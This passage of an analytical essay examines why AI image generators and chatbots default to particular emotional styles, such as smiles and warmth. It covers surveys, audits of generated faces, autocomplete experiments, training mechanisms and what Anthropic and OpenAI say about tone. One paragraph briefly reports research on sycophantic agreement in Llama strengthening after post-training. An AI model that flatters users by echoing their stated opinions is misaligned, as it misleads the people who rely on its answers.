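Some users may welcome an emotional style from a chatbot that they would find inappropriate from someone in their own country. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries about using chatbots for emotional support. Those who had done so highly rated the chance to express feelings without fear of human judgment (4.10 out of 5). A man whose family would disapprove of his complaining might like a chatbot partly because it departs from local norms and does not enforce his family's rule.

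Users in the United Kingdom and the United States viewed such support more favourably than users in continental Europe did, even after the researchers accounted for age, religion, social status and other characteristics. This is consistent with chatbots having an Anglo-American manner that suits Anglo-American users, but country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation in people's views. Rates of use also differed within continental Europe, with about half of the Spanish respondents having used a chatbot for support, compared with about a fifth in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The survey did not measure tone, and only users rated the chatbots, so the ratings exclude anyone whom the tone put off at the start.

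### What viewers say about generated faces

People make more specific complaints about expression when they look at pictures. In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) had 20 Chinese, 7 Japanese and 9 Korean participants generate "an attractive East Asian woman" with DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. They then had the participants review the 675 pictures and explain whether any seemed biased.

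The researchers recorded 284 complaints and classed 144 of them as Westernisation. Most of these were about makeup, skin tone or facial features, but 14 were about a big, toothy smile. One Chinese participant said that Stable Diffusion "always produces a very exaggerated big smile." Another thought a DALL·E face looked like a "very confident and sunny" American-born Chinese woman.

The second remark identifies the smile as specifically American, which the counts of generated smiles could not do. But it is one viewer's impression, and no Americans looked at the pictures. They might also have found the grin excessive. The word "attractive" may have steered the models towards advertising, where people everywhere smile more than they do in daily life.

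Midjourney, which hardly ever drew a smile in Weinmann and colleagues' portraits, received the highest satisfaction score here, 72 out of 100, compared with 63 for DALL·E and 52 for Stable Diffusion. Smiles may have contributed to the gap, but participants had other reasons to dislike Stable Diffusion, including the revealing clothes it drew. Drawing more reserved faces would not please everyone. Nine complaints were about a dull or timid gaze, which one participant connected with a Western stereotype of docile East Asians, and nine were about a gaze too fierce.

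In *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), small groups from eight countries judged 312 pictures made by Google's Gemini. The Mexican, Swiss and Irish groups all complained of "Americanisation", but their examples were not about faces. The Mexican group, for instance, blamed the Pixar film *Coco* for colourful decorations that are not part of everyday life. The paper reports no finding about smiling. One Irish evaluator did comment on expression, joking about people "looking adoringly at a pint of Guinness", but this is a stereotype of Ireland rather than an example of Americanisation.

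Participants in the project's earlier workshops wanted evaluators to consider posture, gait and greetings such as bowing and cheek-kissing. One Swiss participant found the pictures unsettling but could not say why, and wondered whether knowing that they were generated had biased her. Misplaced expressions could cause such unease, but so could many other flaws in a generated picture. A researcher could test this by showing people the same picture with only the expression changed.

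### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

The experiment that comes closest to testing a change in people's own expression studied their writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, then drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of them to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed, ran to at most ten words and could be accepted with the Tab key.

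The researchers converted each essay into an embedding and measured how similar the Indian and American essays on each topic were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity was 0.48 when neither group had suggestions and 0.54 when both did.

AI suggestions might have changed both groups' writing, so the researchers also compared essays when only one group had them. When only the Indians had suggestions, their essays were more similar to the Americans' unaided writing than unaided Indian essays were (d = 0.22). When only the Americans had suggestions, the two groups' essays also became more alike, but by about half as much (d = 0.12). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI pushed Indian writing towards Western styles more than it pushed American writing towards Indian ones.

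That is a reasonable reading, but the Indian participants also accepted more help. The model supplied 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's. If both groups were drifting towards the same bland style, the group that accepted more of the model's text would drift further. The result is also less certain than the paper's statistics imply, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent evidence although they come from only 118 people.

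The email is the most relevant task here because asking a boss for time off takes tact. A simple classifier could tell Indian emails from American ones 82.9% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they had them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time for the group with suggestions, since 36 of its 65 members were Indian. The suggestions had therefore removed most of the difference that the classifier could detect.

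This is good evidence that people's writing became more alike, but it doesn't show that the emails became American. The researchers trained a new classifier for each condition, so we can't tell from the lower score whose style changed. They could have run the classifier trained on unaided emails on the aided Indian emails and counted how many it labeled American.

The paper warns that AI suggestions could encourage a direct, informal tone that would offend superiors in more hierarchical cultures. But it did not measure tone, and one of the most common suggestions for the email was "finds you well", a stock phrase in formal correspondence.

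The researchers did not measure emotional expression either. One pair of essays about the Hindu festival of Diwali hints at what they might have found. The participant who wrote unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while the one who received suggestions called it a time of "happiness and warmth". But the researchers chose this pair to illustrate a loss of cultural detail, and two people may describe a festival differently for many reasons. They could easily count the emotion words in the 472 essays they collected.

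### From altered text to altered norms

Even a large rise in emotion words would not show that the writers had changed. Suppose that people use 2 emotion words per 100 when writing alone, and that the model's suggestions contain 6 per 100. If the model supplies 53% of an essay and the writer's own words stay the same, the essay will contain

0.53 × 6 + 0.47 × 2 ≈ 4.1

emotion words per 100. The rate has doubled, although nobody has changed a habit. Counting only the words that people typed themselves would avoid this problem, and Agarwal and colleagues' logs should make that possible.

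To detect a lasting change, researchers would also have to see how people write later, without the tool. Agarwal and colleagues' participants took part only once, and the Indian participants who received suggestions spent about three minutes on each task. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also measured only immediate responses. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others which suggests that effects can outlast the text itself. In it, writing with an opinionated model moved people's own views towards the model's. But an opinion on one topic is probably easier to change than a way of thanking or apologising that someone has practised since childhood.

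A stronger test would give some people a warm writing assistant and others a plain one for several months, then have both groups write to colleagues without an assistant. Both groups would also fill in a display-rule questionnaire, because people can pick up a gushing style and still think it improper. To show that the change was towards an American norm, researchers would need American writing as a baseline and a warm assistant that was not designed to match it.

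Norms belong to groups, so they could also shift while each writer's habits stay the same. If most emails in an office open with good wishes from an AI assistant, a colleague who writes only "Report attached" may start to seem curt. Researchers would have to ask the recipients about this, and they might have to do so over many years, since the smile took about 50 years to spread through American yearbooks.

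Exposure could also have the opposite effect. If a phrase becomes known as something a chatbot would write, like the one behind the airbag cartoons, people may avoid it when they want to sound sincere.

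## Why models settle on particular expressions

A developer who wanted to change a model's default expression would first need to know which stage of training produced it. Collecting photographs from more countries would help little if a later stage made every face cheerful. Researchers have examined most of the stages, but usually to study gender, beauty or political opinion rather than smiles, so much of the evidence is indirect.

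### What developers collect

The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion learned from a collection that LAION, a non-profit, assembled. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the collection's history. LAION gathered links to 5.86 billion web images, along with the descriptions that the websites supplied, and then selected about 1.2 billion with English captions. Some 36% of this selection came from 25 web domains, mostly online shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts.

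Shops and stock-photo agencies pay people to look happy, so their photos may contain more smiles than family albums do, though nobody appears to have counted. Also, a photo with an English caption isn't necessarily American.

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping only English captions in the training data made models worse at tasks involving other cultures. Training on worldwide data first and English data afterwards improved performance on those tasks without lowering scores on standard tests. The models studied match pictures with text rather than generate pictures.

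The example conversations used to train chatbots can be just as skewed towards English. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that English made up 87% of one such collection and 99.9% of another. There is strong evidence that training data leans towards English, but little evidence that this causes generated faces to smile.

### Captions that leave out the smile

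A prompt such as "a portrait of a teacher" most resembles captions that don't mention an expression, so a model's default expression depends on which faces have such captions. The same photographs could therefore produce quite different defaults if they were captioned differently. Suppose that 60 of 100 training portraits show a smile. If the captions mention 30 of those smiles and no other expressions, 30 of the 70 portraits with no expression in the caption show a smile, or 43%. If the captions instead leave out every smile but describe 20 of the other faces as "serious" or "sad", 60 of the 80 portraits with no expression in the caption show a smile, or 75%.

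*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found a similar effect for gender. An image model seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training pictures, but the average exaggeration fell to 0.68% when the researchers used the training captions as prompts. It was larger for captions that didn't indicate gender. This is good evidence that unmentioned features matter, though an auditor would have to repeat the test with smiles. Captions can raise or lower the smile rate, depending on which expressions their writers think worth mentioning.

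### Filtering by predicted beauty

LAION also scored its images with a program that predicts, on a scale of 1 to 10, how much people will like a picture, and developers often train on the high-scoring images. Taylor and colleagues found that about 60% of the images used to build the program came from an English-language photography competition. Most of the others came from a project whose raters were largely Western AI enthusiasts, and its 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings.

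Pictures entered under the competition's negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A program that learned from those scores might therefore mark down frightened or unhappy faces. Similarly, *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) found that, in ratings of 347 images, both people and AI evaluators gave lower beauty scores to images they associated with disgust, anxiety or disappointment.

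However, removing unhappy faces would not change the smile rate much. If 60 of 100 portraits show a smile, 30 are neutral and 10 are sad, deleting all the sad ones raises the rate only to 67%. The program also doesn't seem to require a smile. Its highest-scoring kinds of art included painted portraits, few of which show a grin, and photographs by Southworth and Hawes, a Boston studio of the 1840s and 1850s, when sitters rarely smiled. Filtering probably reduces the range of negative expressions, but it only weakly explains why a model draws a smile on nearly everyone.

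### How training can amplify a majority

Even if people smile in 60% of the training portraits, that does not explain why DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL drew smiles on 97% to 100% of faces in one audit. Some later step must have increased the share of smiles, which could happen in two simple ways.

The first is sharpening, which makes likely outcomes still more likely. One way to sharpen is to square each probability and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With 60% smiling and 40% not, this gives

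0.60² / (0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%.

The second is a reward. In post-training, developers often adjust a model to earn higher scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which outputs people will prefer, while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case, the new probability of an output *x* is

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains, such training can be understood as redistributing probability among outputs the model could already produce. If a smile earns β more reward than a straight face, its odds are multiplied by e, or about 2.72. The original odds of 1.5 become 4.08, which is a probability of 80%.

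The two mechanisms affect differences between cultures in opposite ways, as the imaginary countries A and B from the start show.

| | All portraits | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures that show a smile | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| After squaring | 69% | 31% | 84% |
| After the reward for smiling | 80% | 64% | 86% |

Squaring the probabilities to sharpen them widens the gap between the countries from 30 points to more than 50, because it strengthens whichever expression is in the majority in each country. The reward narrows the original gap to about 22 points, because it pushes both countries towards smiling. A model that has learned the difference between the countries could therefore exaggerate it after sharpening and understate it after a reward.

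Many image generators use a technique called guidance. At each step of removing noise, they compare the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference. This strengthens whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from pictures in general. Guidance acts on the whole image and has no separate setting for smiles.

### Preference ratings

People may prefer smiling portraits, and reward models learn from their choices. The best evidence comes from *Position*, which tested whether reward models would choose an unhappy face when the prompt specified one. The researchers generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and had each reward model score both versions. HPSv3, a widely used reward model, scored the angry face higher in only 19% of cases, the fearful face in 32% and the sad face in 44%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.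 BLIP, which matches pictures with text but is not trained on preferences, scored the angry, fearful and sad faces higher in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases.

DanceFlux, which failed on most negative emotions in the test described earlier, is the image generator Flux Dev with further training based on an older HPS model and a measure of how well pictures match their prompts. The scores below compare how strongly the two generators' faces showed the requested emotion, as measured by BLIP on 30 prompts per emotion.

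| Requested emotion | Flux Dev | DanceFlux |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Fear | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sadness | 0.48 | 0.36 |

This is the closest thing to a before-and-after experiment on facial expressions, and it suggests that preference training can make generated faces happier. But every prompt named an emotion, so it does not measure which expression a model produces by default. A preference for happy faces over angry ones also may not mean a preference for happy faces over neutral ones.

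Raters may not be rewarding smiles in ordinary portraits. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 facial features one at a time and recorded how seven scoring models responded. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences. Smiling, one of the 40 features, was not among the five strongest correlations for any of them. ImageReward gave lower scores to faces with slightly open mouths. Smiling could still have had a moderate effect, since a feature could correlate at almost 0.37 with HPSv3's score and still miss its top five.

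Smiles could also increase as a side effect. When Mannering and colleagues tuned two image models with such rewards, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. Image models tend to show women smiling more often than men, so the smile rate could rise even if the reward model did not score smiling faces higher.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, confirm that rewards can change features that the prompt leaves open. They started with images of people from particular groups and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward score, using prompts that did not specify race. When the score came from ImageReward or HPS, software classified more than 80% of the images of Black people as images of White people after the adjustment. Prompts often leave expression open too.

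It is less clear whose preferences these are. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40, but their age doesn't show which display rules they follow. According to *Position*, the developers of HPSv3 trained the model only on pairs where annotator agreement gave more than 95% confidence. If Japanese and American annotators had disagreed about a grin, the developers would probably have excluded that pair. A reward model built this way cannot learn that tastes differ between cultures, even if its annotators come from many countries.

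### Models before and after post-training

Ryan and colleagues compared language models before and after post-training. They asked nine versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 245 survey questions on global issues and measured how closely the answers matched those of people in seven countries. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers matched Nigerians' 2.5 percentage points more than Americans', but afterwards they matched Americans' 3.5 points more than Nigerians'. Its answers also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in China and Jordan, but not relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia, so the shift was not towards the United States alone. The study measured opinions rather than emotions.

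American raters cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4 supplied the preference ratings for three of the four finished chat models. Ryan and colleagues also found that the reward model behind one of them, Starling, ranked countries much as Americans did in opinion polls, but the chatbot tuned with it did not rank them that way. They suggest that a reward has little influence on a chatbot's answers about subjects that the training prompts don't cover.

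*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of coverage directly. The study post-trained three open models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance, by an average of about 12 points for Llama on party questions. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the majority, but usually by less than the training data did.

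Greetings, praise and sympathy are common in many kinds of chats, so post-training probably covers them well, and a modest preference for one style in the examples could become a strong tendency in the model. Condolences in Akan are likely to be much rarer. A chatbot could therefore have a very consistent manner in everyday conversation but an unpredictable one in unfamiliar situations.

Studies disagree about which part of post-training matters most. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that learning from example answers set a model's stance on issues such as abortion, and that later training on two popular sets of preference data barely changed it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages with different data. Think lost most of its variety while learning from examples and Instruct during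 preference training, but they ended up about equally repetitive.

The direction of change also varies by model. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to do so. Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese, so the developer's country does not predict the direction of the change.

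Researchers also cannot treat pretraining and preferences as separate causes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed in the values they rewarded, even when the researchers controlled the source and amount of preference data. Some of what looks like raters' taste may come from the text used to pretrain the underlying model.

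### Written character guidelines

Some developers also write guidelines for how a chatbot should behave, for instance that it should be warm, and use them in training or place them before every conversation. Such instructions can change a model's tone, as in the six-country experiment described earlier, where researchers used them to give GPT-4o either a plain or a friendly manner. The experiment doesn't show how much of a commercial chatbot's default tone comes from its guidelines. Measuring that would require comparing the same model with and without them.

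The effect of a guideline also depends on the earlier stages. "Be warm" does not specify how warm, or by whose standards, so the model has to fill in the details from its training data. If that data is mostly English, the same instruction could make the model express warmth as English speakers do in every language. It could also make the model's manner differ between languages, as Anthropic found in Claude but could not fully explain.

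### Favouring typical outputs

Raters may also sharpen a model's habits without preferring any particular emotion. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues on typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to favour text that a model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose that this adds α × ln p_old(x) to the reward. The formula for reward-tuned probabilities then becomes

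p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(x) / β).

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and training squares the probabilities, as in the example. "Congratulations!" could become a chatbot's standard reply to good news simply because it was already the most common one.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose among options that should have been equally likely gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases, the preferred answer led by more than 14 units of log-odds, or over a million to one. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. This may help explain why raising the temperature did so little to vary most models' answers about emotion.

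But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that models' answers can also vary more than people's, depending on the model and the data. There is good evidence of typicality bias in text generally, but researchers have not yet tested for it in smiles or condolences.

### American data and its rivals

The usual explanation for cheerful models is that they learned from American data. Three other explanations also fit many of the facts but make different predictions.

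| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| American data | Output matches American behaviour better than German or Brazilian behaviour in the same situation, and the match weakens if developers remove American data |
| Posed photographs | Portraits smile much more than people at work, whatever the country |
| Service work | A chatbot is warmer as an assistant than when it writes a letter for a fictional character |
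| Agreeable output | Models become more positive in preference training, wherever the developer and data come from |

Surveys of values provide the best support for the explanation that models learn their norms from American training data. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, with survey data from six countries. When the prompts named no country, the models' combined answers were by far the closest to Americans' answers. But in the tests of emotion, models described White Americans as friendlier and less proud than White Americans described themselves, which is hard to explain if the models simply copied Americans.

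For pictures, the posing explanation fits the evidence better. In the audits described earlier, DALL·E 3 drew smiles far more often in portraits than in pictures of workers. *Strike a POSE* (2026) found that all four generators it tested drew women smiling and posing more often than men, and working less often. Smiles and poses therefore tend to appear together, although women may also smile more for other reasons. Ginosar and colleagues documented the rise of the camera smile in American yearbooks, and legislators in Seoul now smile for the camera too. The rival explanations therefore overlap, because a model could learn an originally American custom from photographs taken in Seoul.

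The service explanation applies mainly to chatbots. Developers train them to help strangers politely, as a hotel receptionist does, and a receptionist's cheerfulness reveals little about how people behave at home. This explanation has hardly any direct evidence. Even if it were correct, the default would not be culturally neutral, because customers in Tokyo and Texas expect different things from a receptionist.

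Developers everywhere might also reward agreeable answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. These parts existed before post-training, but the effect of the ten strongest more than doubled afterwards. Agreeing with an opinion is different from smiling, though. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that nearly all models chose a positively framed option over a negatively framed one, such as "10% failure rate". On tasks about emotions, however, the models were biased in different directions.

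Midjourney drew smiles on fewer than 1% of portraits, which makes it hard to claim that all developers reward smiles. Sharpening could explain both extremes if a small majority of Midjourney's training portraits had neutral faces. Midjourney's low rate could also come from a company preference for moody pictures.

Models from different developers may also be similar because developers copy one another. Liu and colleagues found that small models trained on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks picked up its opinions, even though none of the tasks asked for an opinion. If a chatbot's manner spreads in the same way, one company's early choices could appear in models from several countries. That might help explain why the Western and Chinese image models described earlier drew similar people.

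### An analogy from political neutrality

If developers' choices determined a model's manner, models from different companies should differ more than one model does between languages. No study has made this comparison for emotional expression, but *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) made it for politics. The researchers had 11 models from five countries write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic, each model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutral passages. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two arguments.

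Prompt language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model accounted for 12%. The average of ten models also predicted the eleventh model's pattern across languages and topics fairly well (a correlation of 0.61). If emotional expression varied in the same way, causes that models share, such as web text, would deserve more attention than the preferences of any one company.

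The analogy has limits. Only 12% of the variation was systematic, and most of the rest came from how the researchers worded the request. All the models received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation could have shifted them all the same way. The differences between languages matched measures of cultural values no better than chance. A chatbot's tone could likewise change from Hindi to Russian without following Indian or Russian norms.

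### What a causal test would require

To find out what causes a default, researchers would have to train several versions of the same model that differ in one respect at a time. They could adapt Liu and colleagues' experiment by training each version on portraits with the same captions but a different share of smiling people (0%, 10%, 20% and so on), then measuring how often each version produces smiles when the prompt mentions no emotion.

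*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) compared a model trained on survey data from many countries with one trained on the same data without the United States and Australia. A similar comparison could test how American photographs affect the expressions in generated images. The removed photographs should be replaced by an equal number from elsewhere so that both models have the same amount of training data. To separate the effect of nationality from that of posing, researchers would need at least four training sets of equal size: posed American, candid American, posed Japanese and candid Japanese. If posing matters more, models trained on either posed set should produce many smiles. If nationality matters more, models trained on the two American sets should produce similar expressions.

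A separate experiment could test how raters' preferences affect the expressions a model generates. People in the United States, Japan and Nigeria would choose between pairs of portraits that differ only in the smile. Researchers would train one reward model on each country's choices and use each to tune a copy of the same image generator. If all three copies then produced more smiles, a shared liking for smiles would be the better explanation. If only the copy tuned on American choices did, the raters' culture would matter. Repeating the experiment with several base models and random seeds would show whether the result depended on one unusual training run.

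Tracing a model's habit to its source can also help. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Someone could search for stock phrases of comfort in the same way, then remove them and retrain the model.

Outsiders can run these tests only on open models. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose enough, and even the published description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gives little detail about its training data beyond that it was varied, partly synthetic and filtered. A developer could run the same tests on its own models, starting with the easiest, which is to turn off a model's character guidelines and measure what changes.

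## What the findings mean for claims of pluralistic alignment

A developer who could set a model's default emotional expression precisely would still have to choose the default. Calling the goal "pluralistic" does not settle that choice, because researchers use the word for at least three aims, and a model can achieve one while failing another.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined the three forms of pluralistic alignment that later work has adopted. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each form is a separate empirical claim and needs its own evidence. Researchers have mostly applied these forms to opinions and values, so the definitions need some adapting to cover smiles and congratulations.

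### Three forms of pluralism

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. For a question x, the window is the set of all reasonable answers,

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x},

and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that it presents all of them. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

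Steerable pluralism requires that, given a question x and a requested attribute a, such as a culture or a value, the model's answer M(x, a) faithfully reflect a. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts both cultural adaptation and personalization under this heading. A model that fills every "Japanese" reply with apologies has responded to the instruction, but it may have produced a caricature rather than a faithful answer.

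Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer about as often as a chosen population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes this as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, P_H is the share of people who give it, and g is the population and setting under comparison.

| Form | Smiling | Politeness | Excitement and calm |
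|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | A set of portraits covers the expressions that local people consider normal | Asked how to decline an invitation, the model offers both direct and softened refusals | Asked for a message of congratulation, it drafts an excited one and a calm one |
| Steerable | Asked for a portrait for a Nigerian school's website, it draws an expression that Nigerians find suitable | Told that the reader is a Korean supervisor, it uses the right speech level | Asked to stay calm, it does so for the whole conversation |
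| Distributional | The smile rate matches that of real photographs taken for the same purpose | Softened refusals are as common as among people in the same role | Excited and calm replies are as common as among people in the same role |

Overton pluralism works poorly for tone. If someone mentions that she has passed her driving test, loud congratulations and a quiet "well done" are both reasonable, but a reply containing both would be absurd. A chatbot can set out three opinions on immigration in one reply, but each reply has only one tone. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this form of pluralism needs long answers with room for several views.

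Showing a range of emotional expression works better when a user has asked for options, such as three drafts of a condolence letter, or when an image generator produces several pictures at once. Even then, covering the range does not make the proportions right. Suppose 70% of a country's portraits show a broad smile, 20% a small one, 8% a neutral face and 2% a frown. A set of four pictures with one of each would cover the full range, but 25% of the set would show a frown, compared with 2% of the country's portraits.

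A developer could also truthfully claim Overton pluralism for a model that addresses everyone in the same gushing tone. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains even a small model to present several defensible perspectives. That goal concerns the content of a reply, so a model could fully meet it without ever changing its tone.

### When 60% prefer reserve

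Suppose that 60% of a population prefers reserved replies and 40% prefers expressive ones. A model that is always reserved follows the majority norm, but it misses the distribution. The total variation distance is

½ × (|1.0 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4,

so 40% of its replies would have to change tone for the overall mix to match.

The model could get a perfect distributional score by randomly choosing a reserved tone 60% of the time. But it would then give people the tone they prefer only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it were always reserved.

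| What the model does | Distance from the population | Users who get the tone they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Is always reserved | 0.40 | 60% |
| Is reserved at random, 60% of the time | 0 | 52% |
| Guesses each user's preference and is right 80% of the time | 0.04 | 80% |
| Follows each user's stated preference | 0 | 100% |

Matching the population is a poor goal by itself for a chatbot, because each reader cares whether the reply suits her, and a model can match the population overall while giving many people unsuitable replies. Checking the distribution makes sense, however, for a set of pictures. If a publisher generates 1,000 portraits of teachers for textbooks, no single portrait has to suit a particular reader, but the whole set gives an impression of how teachers look. The distribution also matters when researchers use a model to simulate a population, which is one of the uses Sorensen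 and colleagues have in mind.

Distributional pluralism also requires a named population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which population that would be for a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT. Tone makes this harder to answer because display rules depend on roles. A developer could compare a chatbot's Japanese replies with how Japanese friends write to one another or how bank clerks write to customers, and the same model might match one and not the other. Survey estimates of human preferences are also uncertain. If 60 of 100 people surveyed preferred reserve, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

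Steering a model by country does not remove the problem, because its response must still favor one side when people within a country are split 60/40. Existing models often fail even to match a country's majority preference. For example, persona prompts failed to reproduce Americans' preference for expressing pride.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic hopes for warmth, playful wit and directness. The document states that Claude can "naturally adapt its tone and approach to match different contexts" while its core identity stays the same. Its examples of contexts are casual conversations and technical discussions, though it also compares Claude to people who adjust their style to whoever they are speaking to. It uses the phrase "culturally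 savvy" for ethical judgment that people from many traditions would respect, and does not promise there that Claude will match anyone's norms of expression.

Anthropic deliberately rejects one common display rule. Many people think it is fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies of this kind. This honesty standard applies in every culture, including those where frankness about a gift would be deeply offensive.

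Anthropic's honesty rules need not prevent Claude from following a custom like taarof. They apply to sincere assertions but not performative ones, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Two Iranians who decline each other's offers usually know this. A foreigner learning Persian may not, so the same polite refusal could be a false statement when Claude makes it to that user.

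Anthropic also recommends imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The company's examples are risky requests, such as questions about dangerous household chemicals, but the exercise also applies to tone. If 1,000 people from the 60/40 population said they had passed a driving test, the best single policy would depend on how much each group minds the wrong tone. A moderately warm reply might bother almost nobody, but if 400 people would find it cold, Claude might do better to look for clues in how each person wrote.

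OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) goes into more detail about tone. It classes warmth and professionalism as "guidelines", the lowest level of authority an instruction can have, so context can override them without an explicit request. If a user opens with a drawn-out "yo", for example, the model should answer in kind. By default it should sound like "a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". OpenAI does not specify which culture's workplace norms apply, although a colleague in Seoul would have to choose a speech level and one in San Francisco would not.

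Another OpenAI rule says that adapting ChatGPT to different places should never override a principle above the guideline level, except where the law requires it. "Be rationally optimistic", which asks the model to be "generally hopeful and positive", is one level above a guideline. Read literally, the rule would let OpenAI make ChatGPT less warm for a particular country but not less hopeful, although any user could ask for a gloomier assistant. OpenAI probably wrote the rule to protect safety and transparency, not cheerfulness. OpenAI also says that optimism does not require a cheerful spin, so the rule may have little practical effect.

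OpenAI's worked examples make its intent clearer. When a user announces in excited slang that she is going to be a lawyer, the approved reply shares her excitement. OpenAI rejects a reply that congratulates her and then asks whether she is ready for the work. The approved reply adapts to the mood she has shown, so it would suit an excited user from any culture. In another example, the model is supposed to accept a compliment gracefully. OpenAI marks deflecting the compliment as a violation, but taarof calls for playing down praise. The rejected reply is cold rather than modest, so OpenAI might still accept a modest Persian reply, but the example doesn't help a model trained on it distinguish the two.

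OpenAI has since updated the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, along with minor edits, but none to the guidance on tone. The product's tone has changed more often. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI updated the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant to be "more conversational", and on 10 February it made the replies "more measured and grounded in tone", so an audit at the end of January would have been out of date within two weeks.

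Neither company promises any of the three forms of pluralism for emotional expression. Their statements about adapting to context come closest to steerable pluralism, with the individual user steering the model. These statements describe intentions rather than results, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### The same values in six languages

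A developer might test whether a model is pluralistic by giving it a survey of values. The journalist Kelsey Piper ran a small test of this kind for the online magazine The Argument. In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) based 15 questions on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Some were statements to agree or disagree with, and others were requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper then asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and in each of the other five languages, which produced 810 answers.

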